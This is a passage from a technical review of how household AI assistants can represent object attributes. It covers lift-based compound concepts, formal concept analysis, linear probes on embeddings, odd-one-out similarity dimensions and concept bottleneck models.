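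Fu and Sridharan multiply the follow rate by the lift because each has a weakness. The follow rate alone would favour objects that the user asks for all the time, and lift alone can exaggerate coincidences in small samples. But multiplying doesn't solve the second problem, because a coincidence can have a follow rate of 1, which leaves the lift unchanged. Suppose a trigger occurred only twice in the 40 records, followed both times by a target that never occurred otherwise. The follow rate is 1 and the lift is 20, so this pattern adds 20, about twenty times as much as the habit that the user repeated twelve times.

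The sum of the concept score and the pattern score represents the user's preferences. The agent combines this sum with two scores that don't use attributes. One measures how well the object fits the situation that the previous command suggests, and the other measures how recently the object came up in the same session.

### Lift and common attributes

The number of objects with both attributes can't be larger than the number with either one. It follows that

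lift(a, b) ≤ 1 / max(P(a), P(b))

If an attribute is true of more than half the objects, its lift with any other attribute stays below 2. The same limit holds for conditional lift, because P(a, b, c) can't exceed P(a, b). In a home with 66 objects, an attribute that is true of 34 or more can therefore never be part of a compound concept. If 40 of the objects were breakable, the agent could not use that attribute to learn that a user with small children avoids breakable things. This loss is often acceptable, because an attribute that most objects share does little to narrow the choice.

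Rare attributes have the opposite advantage. If two attributes have seven objects in common, their lift is at least 2 whenever the product of their separate counts is 231 or less, which is always true when neither attribute applies to more than 15 objects. The lift threshold therefore excludes no pair of such attributes that shares seven objects.

| Objects with a | Objects with b | Objects with both | Lift | Highest possible lift | Result |
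|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | kept |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 9.4 | 9.4 | kept |
| 15 | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 4.4 | kept |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 1.8 | 2.2 | dropped |
| 34 | 34 | 34 | 1.9 | 1.9 | dropped |

The program keeps the two attributes in the third row even though fewer than half of the objects with one also have the other. It drops the attributes in the last row even though they always occur together.

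Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, warn against reading lift without its upper limit. A lift of 1.95 is nearly the maximum when one of the items occurs in half of all cases, but far from it when neither occurs in more than a tenth. In records of more than 340,000 Belgian traffic accidents, they found many combinations of factors whose lift was near 1 but still close to its maximum. They rescale each lift by the range of values it could take, a method from *Standardising the lift of an association rule* (McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan, 2008). This would treat common attributes more fairly, but it would not help with paraphrases, which get the highest possible value on either scale.

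### Paraphrases that look like discoveries

In the second row of the table, two attributes are true of exactly the same seven objects. Their lift is 66 / 7 = 9.4, the highest any pair can reach in this home once the program requires seven shared objects. The attributes could be two different properties that are strongly linked, or one property worded in two ways.

NOVA contains many close synonyms because Suresh and colleagues left them unmerged. Some of the agent's compound concepts combine these synonyms. The concept that contributed most to the banana's score includes both "has a soft interior" and "is soft on the inside", and the top contributor for the apple includes "crisp", "crunchy" and "makes a crunchy sound". These sets reflect the range of English expressions for softness and crunch, but they add little to what a single attribute already records about the fruit.

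Paraphrases can also make the program count one property many times. Three attributes true of the same objects form three pairs and one triple, all of which pass the tests. Four such attributes form 11 sets, and five form 26. The concept score adds a term for each set, so if the table contained five wordings of "soft inside", the banana would get 26 × 0.32, or about 8.2, for its softness instead of 0.32. A property's weight would then depend on how many ways the participants happened to phrase it.

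The repetition has one benefit. If the language models that filled in NOVA missed one of the five wordings for some object, 11 of the 26 sets would still apply to it.

The published rule seems to imply many more compound concepts than Fu and Sridharan report. Fourteen attributes that are true of the same seven objects already form 3,458 sets of two to five, more than the library's total of 2,508. With about 700 attributes per object in NOVA, any seven foods in the kitchen should share many more than fourteen. The banana's score is also too low. Its compound concept about softness has more attributes than the two just quoted, so it must have grown out of a smaller set. Every record involving the larger set also involves the smaller one, which should therefore have added at least another 0.32. But apart from the two about softness and shape, the banana's compound concepts add only 0.19 in total.

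The program may remove sets that largely repeat one another, in a step the paper doesn't describe. If so, repeated counting is a smaller problem than it appears from the formula. The banana example may also be simplified, but that would not explain why the library is so small, so some extra filtering seems likely.

### Coincidences

A lift above a threshold does not show that a compound concept is statistically significant, although Fu and Sridharan describe theirs that way. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, showed this using 9,835 purchases, a month of sales from a grocery shop. They generated artificial purchases in which each product was about as popular as in the real shop but was bought independently of the others. After they removed the rarest combinations, 50 rules linking two products still had a lift above 2. The highest lifts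 always occurred among combinations that only just met the minimum frequency.

The proposed test calculates how probable the observed overlap would be if the two attributes were unrelated. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from an urn without replacement. For attributes that are true of 10 and 12 of the 66 objects, an overlap of 8 or more has a probability of about 3 in a million, so the example with a lift of 4.4 looks convincing on its own.

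But the program has 7.9 million pairs to examine, formed from 3,983 attributes. If the household objects have about 700 attributes each, like NOVA objects in general, the average attribute is true of about 12 of them. Two unrelated attributes that are each true of 12 objects will share seven or more objects about once in 1,800 cases, and they then pass both tests with a lift of at least 3.2. If all the attributes were this common and unrelated, about 4,300 pairs would pass by coincidence. This is only a rough estimate, because the real attributes differ in frequency and many are related, but it shows that the two thresholds do little to exclude coincidental pairs.

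A coincidental overlap is a fact about the 66 objects. It does harm when the agent uses it to apply a preference for one object to six others that share nothing relevant with it. Lake and colleagues point out that people rely on more than co-occurrence when they group attributes. "Can fly", "has wings" and "has feathers" go together because of an underlying cause. Lift can't distinguish a group like that from an accidental one.

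Workflow patterns are much more likely to arise by coincidence. Suppose a user's history contains 20 records of "switch on", with a certain trigger in five and a certain target in six. Two records with both are enough to produce a pattern, since the lift is then 2 × 20 / (5 × 6) = 1.33. If the trigger and target were unrelated, they would still occur together at least twice 48% of the time. With 2,508 compound concepts, there are 6.3 million possible pairs of trigger and target, and at most 150 records to judge them by. So although the method has few settings, it estimates a very large number of quantities from a small sample, which is the problem raised in the argument about variance. Adding up many patterns may average out some of the coincidences.

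### Concepts in SCAN

Other researchers have also defined concepts as sets, without starting from attributes that people wrote down. Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017), in *SCAN*, describe a neural network from DeepMind that learns its basic properties from pictures. One part of the system, trained on images without labels, learns to describe each image by a small number of independent factors, such as the colour of the wall or the identity of an object. A concept is then a set of relevant factors, each with a probability distribution over its values:

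C = {(k, p_k) | k ∈ S}

S contains the factors that matter for the concept. For "apple" these might be size, shape and colour, with most of the probability on small, round and red. All other factors, such as the lighting, can vary. The network learns from examples which factors matter. When Higgins and colleagues taught it "cyan wall" with fifteen increasingly varied pictures, the number of factors it treated as relevant fell from six to four and then to two, the wall's hue and brightness.

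As with compound concepts, a concept with fewer requirements is more general in the hierarchy. SCAN has three operations for moving through the hierarchy. AND joins two concepts, IN COMMON keeps what they share, and IGNORE removes one from the other, so "blue suitcase" IGNORE "suitcase" leaves "blue". Fu and Sridharan's program only joins attributes, as AND does. SCAN's distributions can also express degrees, such as a paler or darker blue, whereas an attribute in NOVA is either present or absent.

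Higgins and colleagues trained the network on 133 of 18,883 possible concepts, with ten pictures of each. They then had it generate pictures of 50 combinations not used in training. The pictures were 79% accurate according to an automatic classifier, compared with 68% and 69% for two earlier models. When the basic factors were less well separated, accuracy fell to between 26% and 42%. This is good evidence that combining properties works when the properties are independent, but the near-synonyms in NOVA are far from independent.

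SCAN's factors have no names until someone attaches words to them by showing examples, and the resulting meanings can be unwelcome. After training on celebrity photographs, SCAN associated "attractive" mainly with young white women.

### Formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille and colleagues in Darmstadt developed in the early 1980s, starts from the same kind of table as Fu and Sridharan. It defines a formal concept as a pair: a set of objects, and the set of all attributes that those objects share. No other object may have all of these attributes. The first section's table, with its four objects and six attributes, contains exactly six formal concepts:

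| Objects | All the attributes they share |
|---|---|
| lamp, chandelier, book, newspaper | none |
| lamp, book, newspaper | can be carried in one hand |
| lamp, chandelier | emits light, contains lightbulbs, can be lit for light |
| book, newspaper | has printing on it, has printed text on the pages, can be carried in one hand |
| lamp | emits light, contains lightbulbs, can be lit for light, can be carried in one hand |
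| none | all six |

Formal concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two share a closest more general concept and a closest more specific one. The lamp, for example, comes below both the things that give light and the things that fit in one hand.

With a minimum lift of 2 and at least two objects per set, Fu and Sridharan's rule would find five compound concepts in this table. Four of them are the three pairs and the triple formed from the attributes about light, and all four describe the lamp and the chandelier. Formal concept analysis has a single concept for these two objects. It puts paraphrases that are true of the same objects into one concept, so they are counted only once. It also keeps "can be carried in one hand", which the lift rule leaves out because it is true of three of the four objects. But it includes every overlap, even accidental ones, because it doesn't test whether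 attributes occur together more often than chance would predict.

The method is also very sensitive to errors in the table. Suppose five attributes are paraphrases of one another and are true of the same eight objects and no others, but each attribute's column is missing the entry for a different one of those objects. A correct table would give one formal concept for these attributes, but the faulty one gives 31, because every combination of the five picks out a different set of objects. NOVA may well contain many such errors, because language models filled in nearly all of its positive entries. Some later versions of the method tolerate errors better by accepting a group if nearly all of its objects have nearly all of its attributes.

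## The case for reading attributes out of learned embeddings

Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o supplied nearly all of NOVA's positive entries, so those networks already contained the information about household objects that the table records. A designer could keep the learned embeddings and read attributes out of them whenever a person needs an explanation. This could cover every object the network has encountered, and it would preserve differences of degree that are lost in a table of ones and zeros.

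The arbitrary coordinates of an embedding are less of an obstacle than they seem, because an attribute doesn't need a coordinate of its own. It is enough if some weighted sum of the coordinates is high for objects that have the attribute and low for the rest:

score(a, x) = w_a · x + b_a

Here x is the object's embedding, w_a is a list of weights for attribute a, and b_a is a constant. In the first section's dense table, the lamp has the entries 1.821, 0.821 and 0.089. With weights of 0.385, 0.385 and −0.192 and a constant of zero, the weighted sum is 1 for the lamp and the chandelier and 0 for the book and the newspaper, which matches the column "emits light". Weights of 0.667, −0.333 and 0.667 give the column "can be carried in one hand". The attributes can still be read from a rotated embedding, because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

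Four objects are too few to show that real embeddings contain attributes. The book and the newspaper have the same row, so there are only three distinct rows, and three weights can reproduce any labels for them. Researchers therefore find the weights on one set of objects and test them on another.

### Mapping in both directions

Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, ran this test on the McRae norms, using 400 objects to fit the weights and 138 to test them. Some embeddings came from counts of which words occur near each other in Wikipedia, and others from word2vec, a network trained to predict neighbouring words in a large collection of news. The norms have 2,526 attributes, so fitting each one separately to 400 objects would have been unreliable. Instead, they used partial least squares regression, which compressed each embedding to 50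 combinations of coordinates that vary together with the attributes, and predicted all the attributes from those.

They then looked for the object whose real row in the norms was closest to the predicted row. At best, the correct object was among the 20 closest in 50% of cases, compared with 3.7% by chance, but it came first in under 4%. The predictions show why it rarely came first. For the jar, the highest attributes were "made of plastic", "is round", "made of metal" and "found in kitchens", and the closest object was a bucket. All four are reasonable, but they don't include having a lid, which distinguishes a jar from a bucket. For seaweed, the mapping predicted "lives in water", which is true but missing from the norms, and "swims", which is false.

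The translation into attributes lost little information about similarity. On 1,288 pairs of nouns, the predicted attribute rows had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for the word2vec embeddings. But the mapping produces a row for any word, including words the attributes don't suit, such as "love", whose top attributes were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp".

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, went in the opposite direction and gave each attribute a vector in the same space as the words. They left the word vectors fixed, started the attribute vectors at random, and adjusted them to maximise

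Σ log σ(v_a · v_x) + (1/20) Σ log σ(−v_b · v_x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first sum covers every attribute a that people listed for an object x, and the second covers attributes b drawn at random, 20 for each listed one. Training therefore moves an attribute towards the objects that have it and away from others. Attribute vectors can also be combined. For example, averaging the vectors for all of a horse's attributes together with "is white", "has a horn" and "is fantastical" gives an estimate of where "unicorn" should be.

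To compare the two directions, Derby and colleagues took as many top-ranked attributes as an object has in the norms, and counted how many of them were correct:

| Method | McRae, training objects | McRae, new objects | CSLB, training objects | CSLB, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares, 50 combinations | 49.5% | 31.7% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| Partial least squares, 120 combinations | 68.7% | 33.0% | 65.4% | 40.7% |
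| Feature2Vec | 90.7% | 35.3% | 90.3% | 44.3% |

Feature2Vec is about 40 points ahead of the smallest model on the training objects but only about 4 points ahead on new ones, so most of its better fit came from memorisation. The scores on new objects are still too low, because the norms leave out many true attributes and predicting one of these counts as an error. But some of the predictions that aren't in the norms are wrong. For "dragon", which is in neither test set, the top ten predictions included both "is big" and "is small".

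### Probes on larger networks

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, dealt with the missing entries by having GPT-4o judge 278 McRae attributes for all 1,854 objects in THINGS, a collection of everyday objects with photographs. "Tastes good" went from 28 objects to 335. For each attribute they then fitted a weighted sum, known as a linear probe, to embeddings from several networks without changing the networks themselves. They scored each probe on objects it had not been fitted to, using

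F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the objects the probe picks that have the attribute, and R is the share of the objects with the attribute that it picks. From this they subtracted the score expected from guessing.

| Embedding | What it learned from | Score above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | images only | 47.0 |
| FastText | text (an older method) | 40.2 |
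| SigLIP before training | nothing | 15.4 |

Swin-V2 is the best argument for leaving learned embeddings as they are. It was trained without text or labels, yet its embeddings predict human-named attributes better than FastText's do. The image networks did about as well as the language models even at predicting what an object is used for.

GPT-4o supplied the labels, so a probe on another language model might partly predict GPT-4o's habits. Oneata and colleagues also used people's ratings of 65 properties, such as brightness and pain, on a seven-level scale. On these ratings, Gemma's typical error was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for GloVe (another older word embedding) and 1.43 for the untrained network, so habits the language models share can't explain the whole result.

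Some kinds of attribute are harder to recover from embeddings than others. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, found that success with word vectors depends heavily on the type of property. As Derby and colleagues summarise it, the vectors predict "is a fruit" well but "is red" less well. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words and found the models weak on what people perceive with their senses or do with their bodies. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and links the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. This weakness matters for a household assistant, which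 often needs to know whether something is hot, heavy or sticky.

Text also leaves out some of what people associate with a word. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) fitted probes for 292 word properties, most of them human ratings. Vectors built from people's behaviour, such as the first words that come to mind, contained information about emotion, agency and morality that text-based vectors lacked. The text-based vectors were all of the older kind, with one fixed vector per word.

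### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Probes reduce the need for norms but don't remove it, because they learn from a table of attributes. Another line of research starts without any attributes. Zheng and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among pictures of three objects. The objects in THINGS can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Researchers have now collected 4.7 million judgments, less than half a percent of that number, so the rest must be inferred from a compact description of each object.

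The description is a vector without negative entries. The model assumes that people keep the two most similar objects together, with some randomness:

p(i and j stay together) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

Fitting starts from random vectors and changes them to make the recorded choices more probable. The result is called sparse because a penalty on the size of the entries pushes most of them to zero. The penalty also removes dimensions that aren't needed to describe any object.

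The four objects from the first section show what the ban on negative entries achieves. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce the cosine between any two of them:

| | dimension 1 | dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| chandelier | 1 | 0 |
| book | 0 | 1 |
| newspaper | 0 | 1 |

With these vectors, the formula gives the book a 50% chance of being the odd one out next to the lamp and the chandelier. Doubling every entry would raise the chance to 88%. The axes are no longer arbitrary, because any rotation would give the chandelier or the book a negative entry.

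People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values. Here they would probably name them "gives light" and "printed matter", which would make the lamp appear slightly printed. The lamp is actually similar to the book because both can be carried in one hand. The choices can't separate portability from print, because both printed objects are portable. A probe with labels recovered portability exactly, so avoiding labels has a drawback.

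A collection of 1,854 objects removes many such coincidences, but not all. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for 66 dimensions of human judgment. Some are clear, such as "food-related" and "red". Others join two properties, such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated", so a reader can't tell from a high value which of the two an object has.

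The number of dimensions varies between studies. *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (Hebart, 2025) describes 49 as largely sufficient. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66, estimated from 4.7 million judgments, and a different fitting procedure found 68 in a set of the same size. These dimensions are useful summaries of how people compare objects, but they shouldn't be treated as a complete list of attributes.

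### The same method applied to networks

The figure of 68 comes from *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), in which Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues treated a network as another participant. They recorded the internal activations of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. Taking three photographs at a time, they computed the dot product of each pair of activations and counted the photograph outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out. They estimated 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices.

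Many of these dimensions were easy to name, including food-related, technology-related, round and green. Weighted sums of the network's activations accounted for over 75% of the variation in every dimension, so the dimensions describe the embedding well. But two raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, and far more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. An embedding with this bias could place an orange close to a ball because both are round, which wouldn't help someone find a substitute snack.

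The bias probably depends on training. VGG-16 learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many networks with people's odd-one-out choices. The networks trained on images with text, and one very large image classifier, came closest to people on almost every human dimension. On triplets where people should agree strongly, these networks made almost no errors, while networks trained on the same 1,000 classes as VGG-16 made many.

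In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the odd one out from sets of objects, and collected 4.7 million answers. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. From these answers they derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and the objects formed clusters much like those in human judgments. They describe the representations as similar to human ones but not identical. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggests one difference, based on a small set of examples. People sometimes match a cat with "meow", while language models more often match it with a rat.

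A model's answers show how it sorts objects, but not whether its embeddings contain the same structure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, examined the embeddings of Llama-3-70B, an open language model from Meta. They gave the model definitions, had it supply the matching words, and took its internal vector just before each word appeared. Similarities between these vectors predicted people's odd-one-out choices 63.2% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and differences between people limit any method to about 67.7%, so the vectors covered 87% of the distance between guessing and that limit. FastText, the older embedding that NOVA beat, scored 48.1% and covered 43%.

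Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to predict human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of different animals. The median correlation was 0.82, so the vectors preserve differences of degree. They captured colour worst, followed by texture and shape, as one would expect of a model trained only on text.

### Finding the parts of an embedding

Researchers don't have to simulate odd-one-out choices to obtain readable dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, start from a table S of similarities between objects and look for a table W, with no negative entries, such that

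S ≈ W Wᵀ

The two-column table for the lamp, chandelier, book and newspaper is a W of this kind. The method chooses the number of columns in W by hiding some of the similarities, trying different numbers of columns, and keeping the number that best predicts the hidden values. The method also works when many similarities are missing from the start.

Mahner and colleagues applied the method to human judgments, brain recordings and the activations of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. It found between 2 and 268 dimensions, depending on the dataset. In the datasets without large gaps, these typically accounted for 88% of the variation in similarity. Thirty runs from different random starts gave much the same dimensions, with reliability above 0.82 in every dataset. This is an improvement on the raw coordinates, which are arbitrary. If the method starts from cosines, rotating the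 embedding doesn't change the result, but stretching it does.

Sparse autoencoders work on the embeddings themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an embedding x into many parts, most of them inactive for any given input, and then rebuilds x from the active ones. In a common version,

z = max(0, Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

E, D, b and c are learned by minimising the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of z. Each entry of z is the strength of one part. Researchers hope that a part will correspond to something a person can name, such as "has a handle", but the training does not require it.

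Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested this hope in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by showing people what activates a part of a network and asking them to predict where it would become active in a new image. The parts were harder to predict in self-supervised networks (which learn without labels) and in large general-purpose ones than in networks trained with labels. Oneata and colleagues' probes produced the opposite ranking. Swin-V2, trained without labels, scored 47.0, while a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled classes scored 29.0. The results are compatible if self-supervised networks spread each attribute over many parts. A probe can combine those parts, but a person who inspects them one at a time will find none that means "has a handle".

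### Does the structure stay the same across tasks?

If an embedding contains stable attributes, different ways of asking about the same objects should give similar answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this two years before NOVA. It compared the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians that resulted from three tasks: listing and verifying attributes, choosing which of two objects is more like a third, and rating pairs from 1 to 7. The human lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians, and the other human judgments came from Americans some twenty years later.

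They reduced each set of answers to a map in three dimensions and measured how much of the variation in distances on one map another could account for:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| lists and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the language models may lack a common core of knowledge behind their answers. The figures could also mean only that GPT-3 was bad at expressing similarity as a number. Its lists and triplets agree as well as people's triplets and ratings do, and both low agreement values involve its ratings. Those ratings also accounted for at most 51% of the variation in any human map, while its lists accounted for 78% to 89%. Flan-T5 XXL, which later did the first round of verification for NOVA, was worse at rating similarity, and its ratings didn't even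 separate the tools from the reptiles.

The choice of objects also inflates the human figures. Any two tasks that separate reptiles from tools will produce similar distances for most pairs of objects, so the 96% figure is weak evidence that people's judgments are equally consistent for the objects in a kitchen.

GPT-3 is now many generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the three tasks on current models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as a basic difference between people and language models. The closest newer evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the examples in the prompt for Llama-3-70B. With 24 examples, the similarities between objects correlated at 0.97 with those from 120 examples. But the task was always the reverse dictionary, so this doesn't show whether the similarities stay stable across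 different tasks.

Other methods of questioning still produce contradictions. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of reading attributes from a language model, which is to compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B associates girls more than boys with being good at maths, and also with being bad at it. Such contradictions occurred for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes tested. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes them, so the measure is partly at fault. But a designer who reads attributes out of a network has to choose a measure, and the choice can change the answer, whereas a fixed table gives the same entry however a program uses it, even if that entry may be wrong.

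### Recovering an attribute and using it

A probe can predict an attribute from an embedding even if the network represents only a correlated one. Oneata and colleagues point out that nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, and food is easy to recognise from a picture, so a probe that detects only food would score well on taste. They found that probes did better on attributes whose objects fall mostly within one broad category, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 for the trained networks. To find out whether a probe detects taste or only food, one would need to test it on foods that most people dislike.

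The untrained network scored 15.4, almost a third of the trained version's score. Even random weights preserve some of the colours and outlines in a photograph, and the probe can learn to use those. The difference between the two scores is therefore a better measure of what training contributed than the trained network's score alone.

Even an attribute that the embedding does represent may play no part in what the network does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't necessarily use the structure they found when writing ordinary text. A direct test would remove the attribute and see whether the output changes. If w is the direction that a probe uses, the altered embedding is

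x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

which gives every object the same score on that probe. If a network still offers the apple after someone has removed "is sweet", that direction was not needed for the choice. A change in the output would be harder to interpret, because removing "tastes good" may also remove much of what marks an object as food.

Fu and Sridharan's assistant needs only an accurate enough table of attributes, and probes could extend that table to objects no participant described, even if the original network doesn't use the attributes. But someone who wants to know why a network chose the apple needs evidence that the named attribute affected the choice. One way to ensure that it does is to train the network to base its decisions on named attributes.

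## The case for training networks to predict named attributes

A household robot gets pictures from a camera, and no table of attributes covers what is in a particular picture. A designer can train a neural network to estimate named attributes from the picture, such as whether the object emits light, has printing on it or has a handle, and have the rest of the program decide from those estimates alone. Researchers first used this arrangement to recognise kinds of objects they had no pictures of, and later to build networks whose decisions a person can inspect and correct.

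### Recognising objects from a description

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, built a program that can detect a kind of animal without any training pictures of it. The program instead uses a description from an early set of norms, the psychologist Daniel Osherson's table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals. It learns one detector per attribute, and can then recognise another kind of animal from that kind's row in the table, without further training. This works because animals share attributes, so a detector for stripes can learn from tigers and then help to identify a zebra. In a longer version of the work, *Attribute-Based Classification for Zero-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, Lampert (2013) tested the method on over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

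If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, the program picks the kind k with the highest score:

score(k) = ∏ p(a_m = A_km | x) / p(a_m = A_km)

Here x is the picture, and A_km is the table's entry (1 or 0) for kind k and attribute m. Each fraction's numerator is the detector's probability that the picture matches the entry, and its denominator is how common that entry is among the training objects.

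Suppose the program has never been shown a picture of a lamp, a chandelier or a newspaper. For a new photograph, its detectors give a probability of 0.7 for "emits light", 0.2 for "has printing on it" and 0.6 for "can be carried in one hand". Half of the training objects emit light, half have printing on them, and 80% can be carried in one hand.

| | emits light | has printing on it | can be carried in one hand | Score |
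|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.68 |
| chandelier | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 4.48 |
| newspaper | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.18 |

The method classifies the object as a chandelier, even though the detector gives a 60% probability that it is portable. Because 80% of objects are portable, a probability of only 60% is evidence against portability. A simpler rule, which picks the kind whose row is closest to the predicted attributes, would have classified the object as a lamp.

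Multiplying the fractions treats every attribute as separate evidence, so near-synonyms count the same property more than once, as they do in Fu and Sridharan's concept score. If the table had five wordings of "can be carried in one hand", the chandelier's factor of 2 for that property would become 32.

### When the detectors are wrong

If each of 85 detectors were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the average picture would have 8.5 wrong attributes, and only about one picture in 7,800 would have none. The rule can tolerate these errors when the candidates differ in many attributes, but not when they differ in only one. For example, a book and a newspaper may differ only in "appears daily", which is hard to see in a photograph.

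Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) argue in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* that attributes are often harder to detect than the objects themselves. One reason is that attributes occur together, so a detector trained only on furry brown bears cannot separate "furry" from "brown". Another is that one word can describe things that look very different, such as a bumpy road and a bumpy rash.

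Their remedy is to train decision trees that account for the detectors' known error rates. The trees are trained on the rows of the table, and each branching point tests one attribute. Suppose the detector for "gray" responds to only 60% of gray things. The elephant's row then goes 60% down the "gray" branch and 40% down the other, so the tree allows for elephants that the detector misses. The trees avoid a detector that responds equally often to gray things and other things, because it provides no information. The method improved recognition on three datasets, but it helps partly by relying less on attributes that are hard to see, including some that a person would consider important.

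### Two functions with attributes between them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as a pair of functions:

ĉ = g(x)  and  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns the input x, usually a picture, into predicted attributes ĉ, and f turns those into the answer ŷ. In the simplest version, each predicted attribute is one number between 0 and 1. Lampert's program also has these two steps, but it uses a table that people filled in to get from attributes to an answer. In a concept bottleneck model, f learns this step from examples, so the model needs training pictures for every answer it can give.

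Each training picture comes with its true attributes c and the right answer y, and there are three ways to use them. In independent training, g learns to predict attributes from pictures, and f learns to predict answers from the true attributes. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

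L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c)

where L_y penalises wrong answers, L_c penalises wrong attributes, and λ sets their relative importance. Joint training lets g change its attribute predictions in ways that help f with the answer.

The bottleneck makes interventions possible. Suppose the model classifies a desk lamp as a chandelier because g gave "can be carried in one hand" a value of 0.2. A person can set the value to 1, and f then computes a new answer. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that interventions can also supply hints before the model makes a mistake. For example, a radiologist could enter that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

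Interventions also address a weakness of probes, which can detect an attribute that the network never uses. In a concept bottleneck model, one can change the attribute and see whether the answer changes. But this tests only f, which predicts the answer from the attributes, and not g, which predicts the attributes from the image. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a bird that certain attributes describe. The scores for several of those attributes rose, and the model still named the right species. Evidently g was using something other than the covered parts.

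### Training on names or on attributes

Learning to predict attributes also changes a network's internal representation, even if no decision depends on the predictions. Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can deep convolutional networks explain the semantic structure that humans see*, trained two copies of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on the same 330,000 photographs of 86 kinds of object. One copy learned to output the object's name, and the other learned to output all the attributes listed for the object in the Leuven norms, a Belgian attribute set. The two copies learned very different similarities between objects. The similarities learned by the copy trained on attributes were closer to people's and better predicted the choices people made when comparing three objects.

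*Beyond Object recognition* (Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers, 2024) describes two theories of the brain's visual pathway for recognising objects. In one, the pathway only assigns objects to categories, which the brain then uses to look up everything else. In the other, the pathway builds a description from which people can name the object, talk about it or use it. The researchers take the result of the experiment as support for the second theory.

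The result is less surprising to someone designing a network. Names make every two kinds equally different, so a network trained only on names gets no information that a cat is more like a dog than like a hammer. The rows of the norms contain that information, because cats and dogs share many attributes. The training targets for the copy trained on attributes therefore included much of the similarity structure on which the researchers later tested it. A third copy, trained to output a word embedding of each name, would have been a useful comparison. If it had done as well, the benefit would have come from giving related objects related targets, and named attributes would have been only one way to do that.

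Eighty-six names may also be too few for a fair test of training on names. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compared networks that learned the 565 names in Ecoset with networks that learned 1,000 names from about the same number of pictures. In most settings, the networks that learned fewer names matched human similarity judgments less closely. AlexNet was an exception, so the number of names may not have mattered much here.

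### What the bottleneck costs

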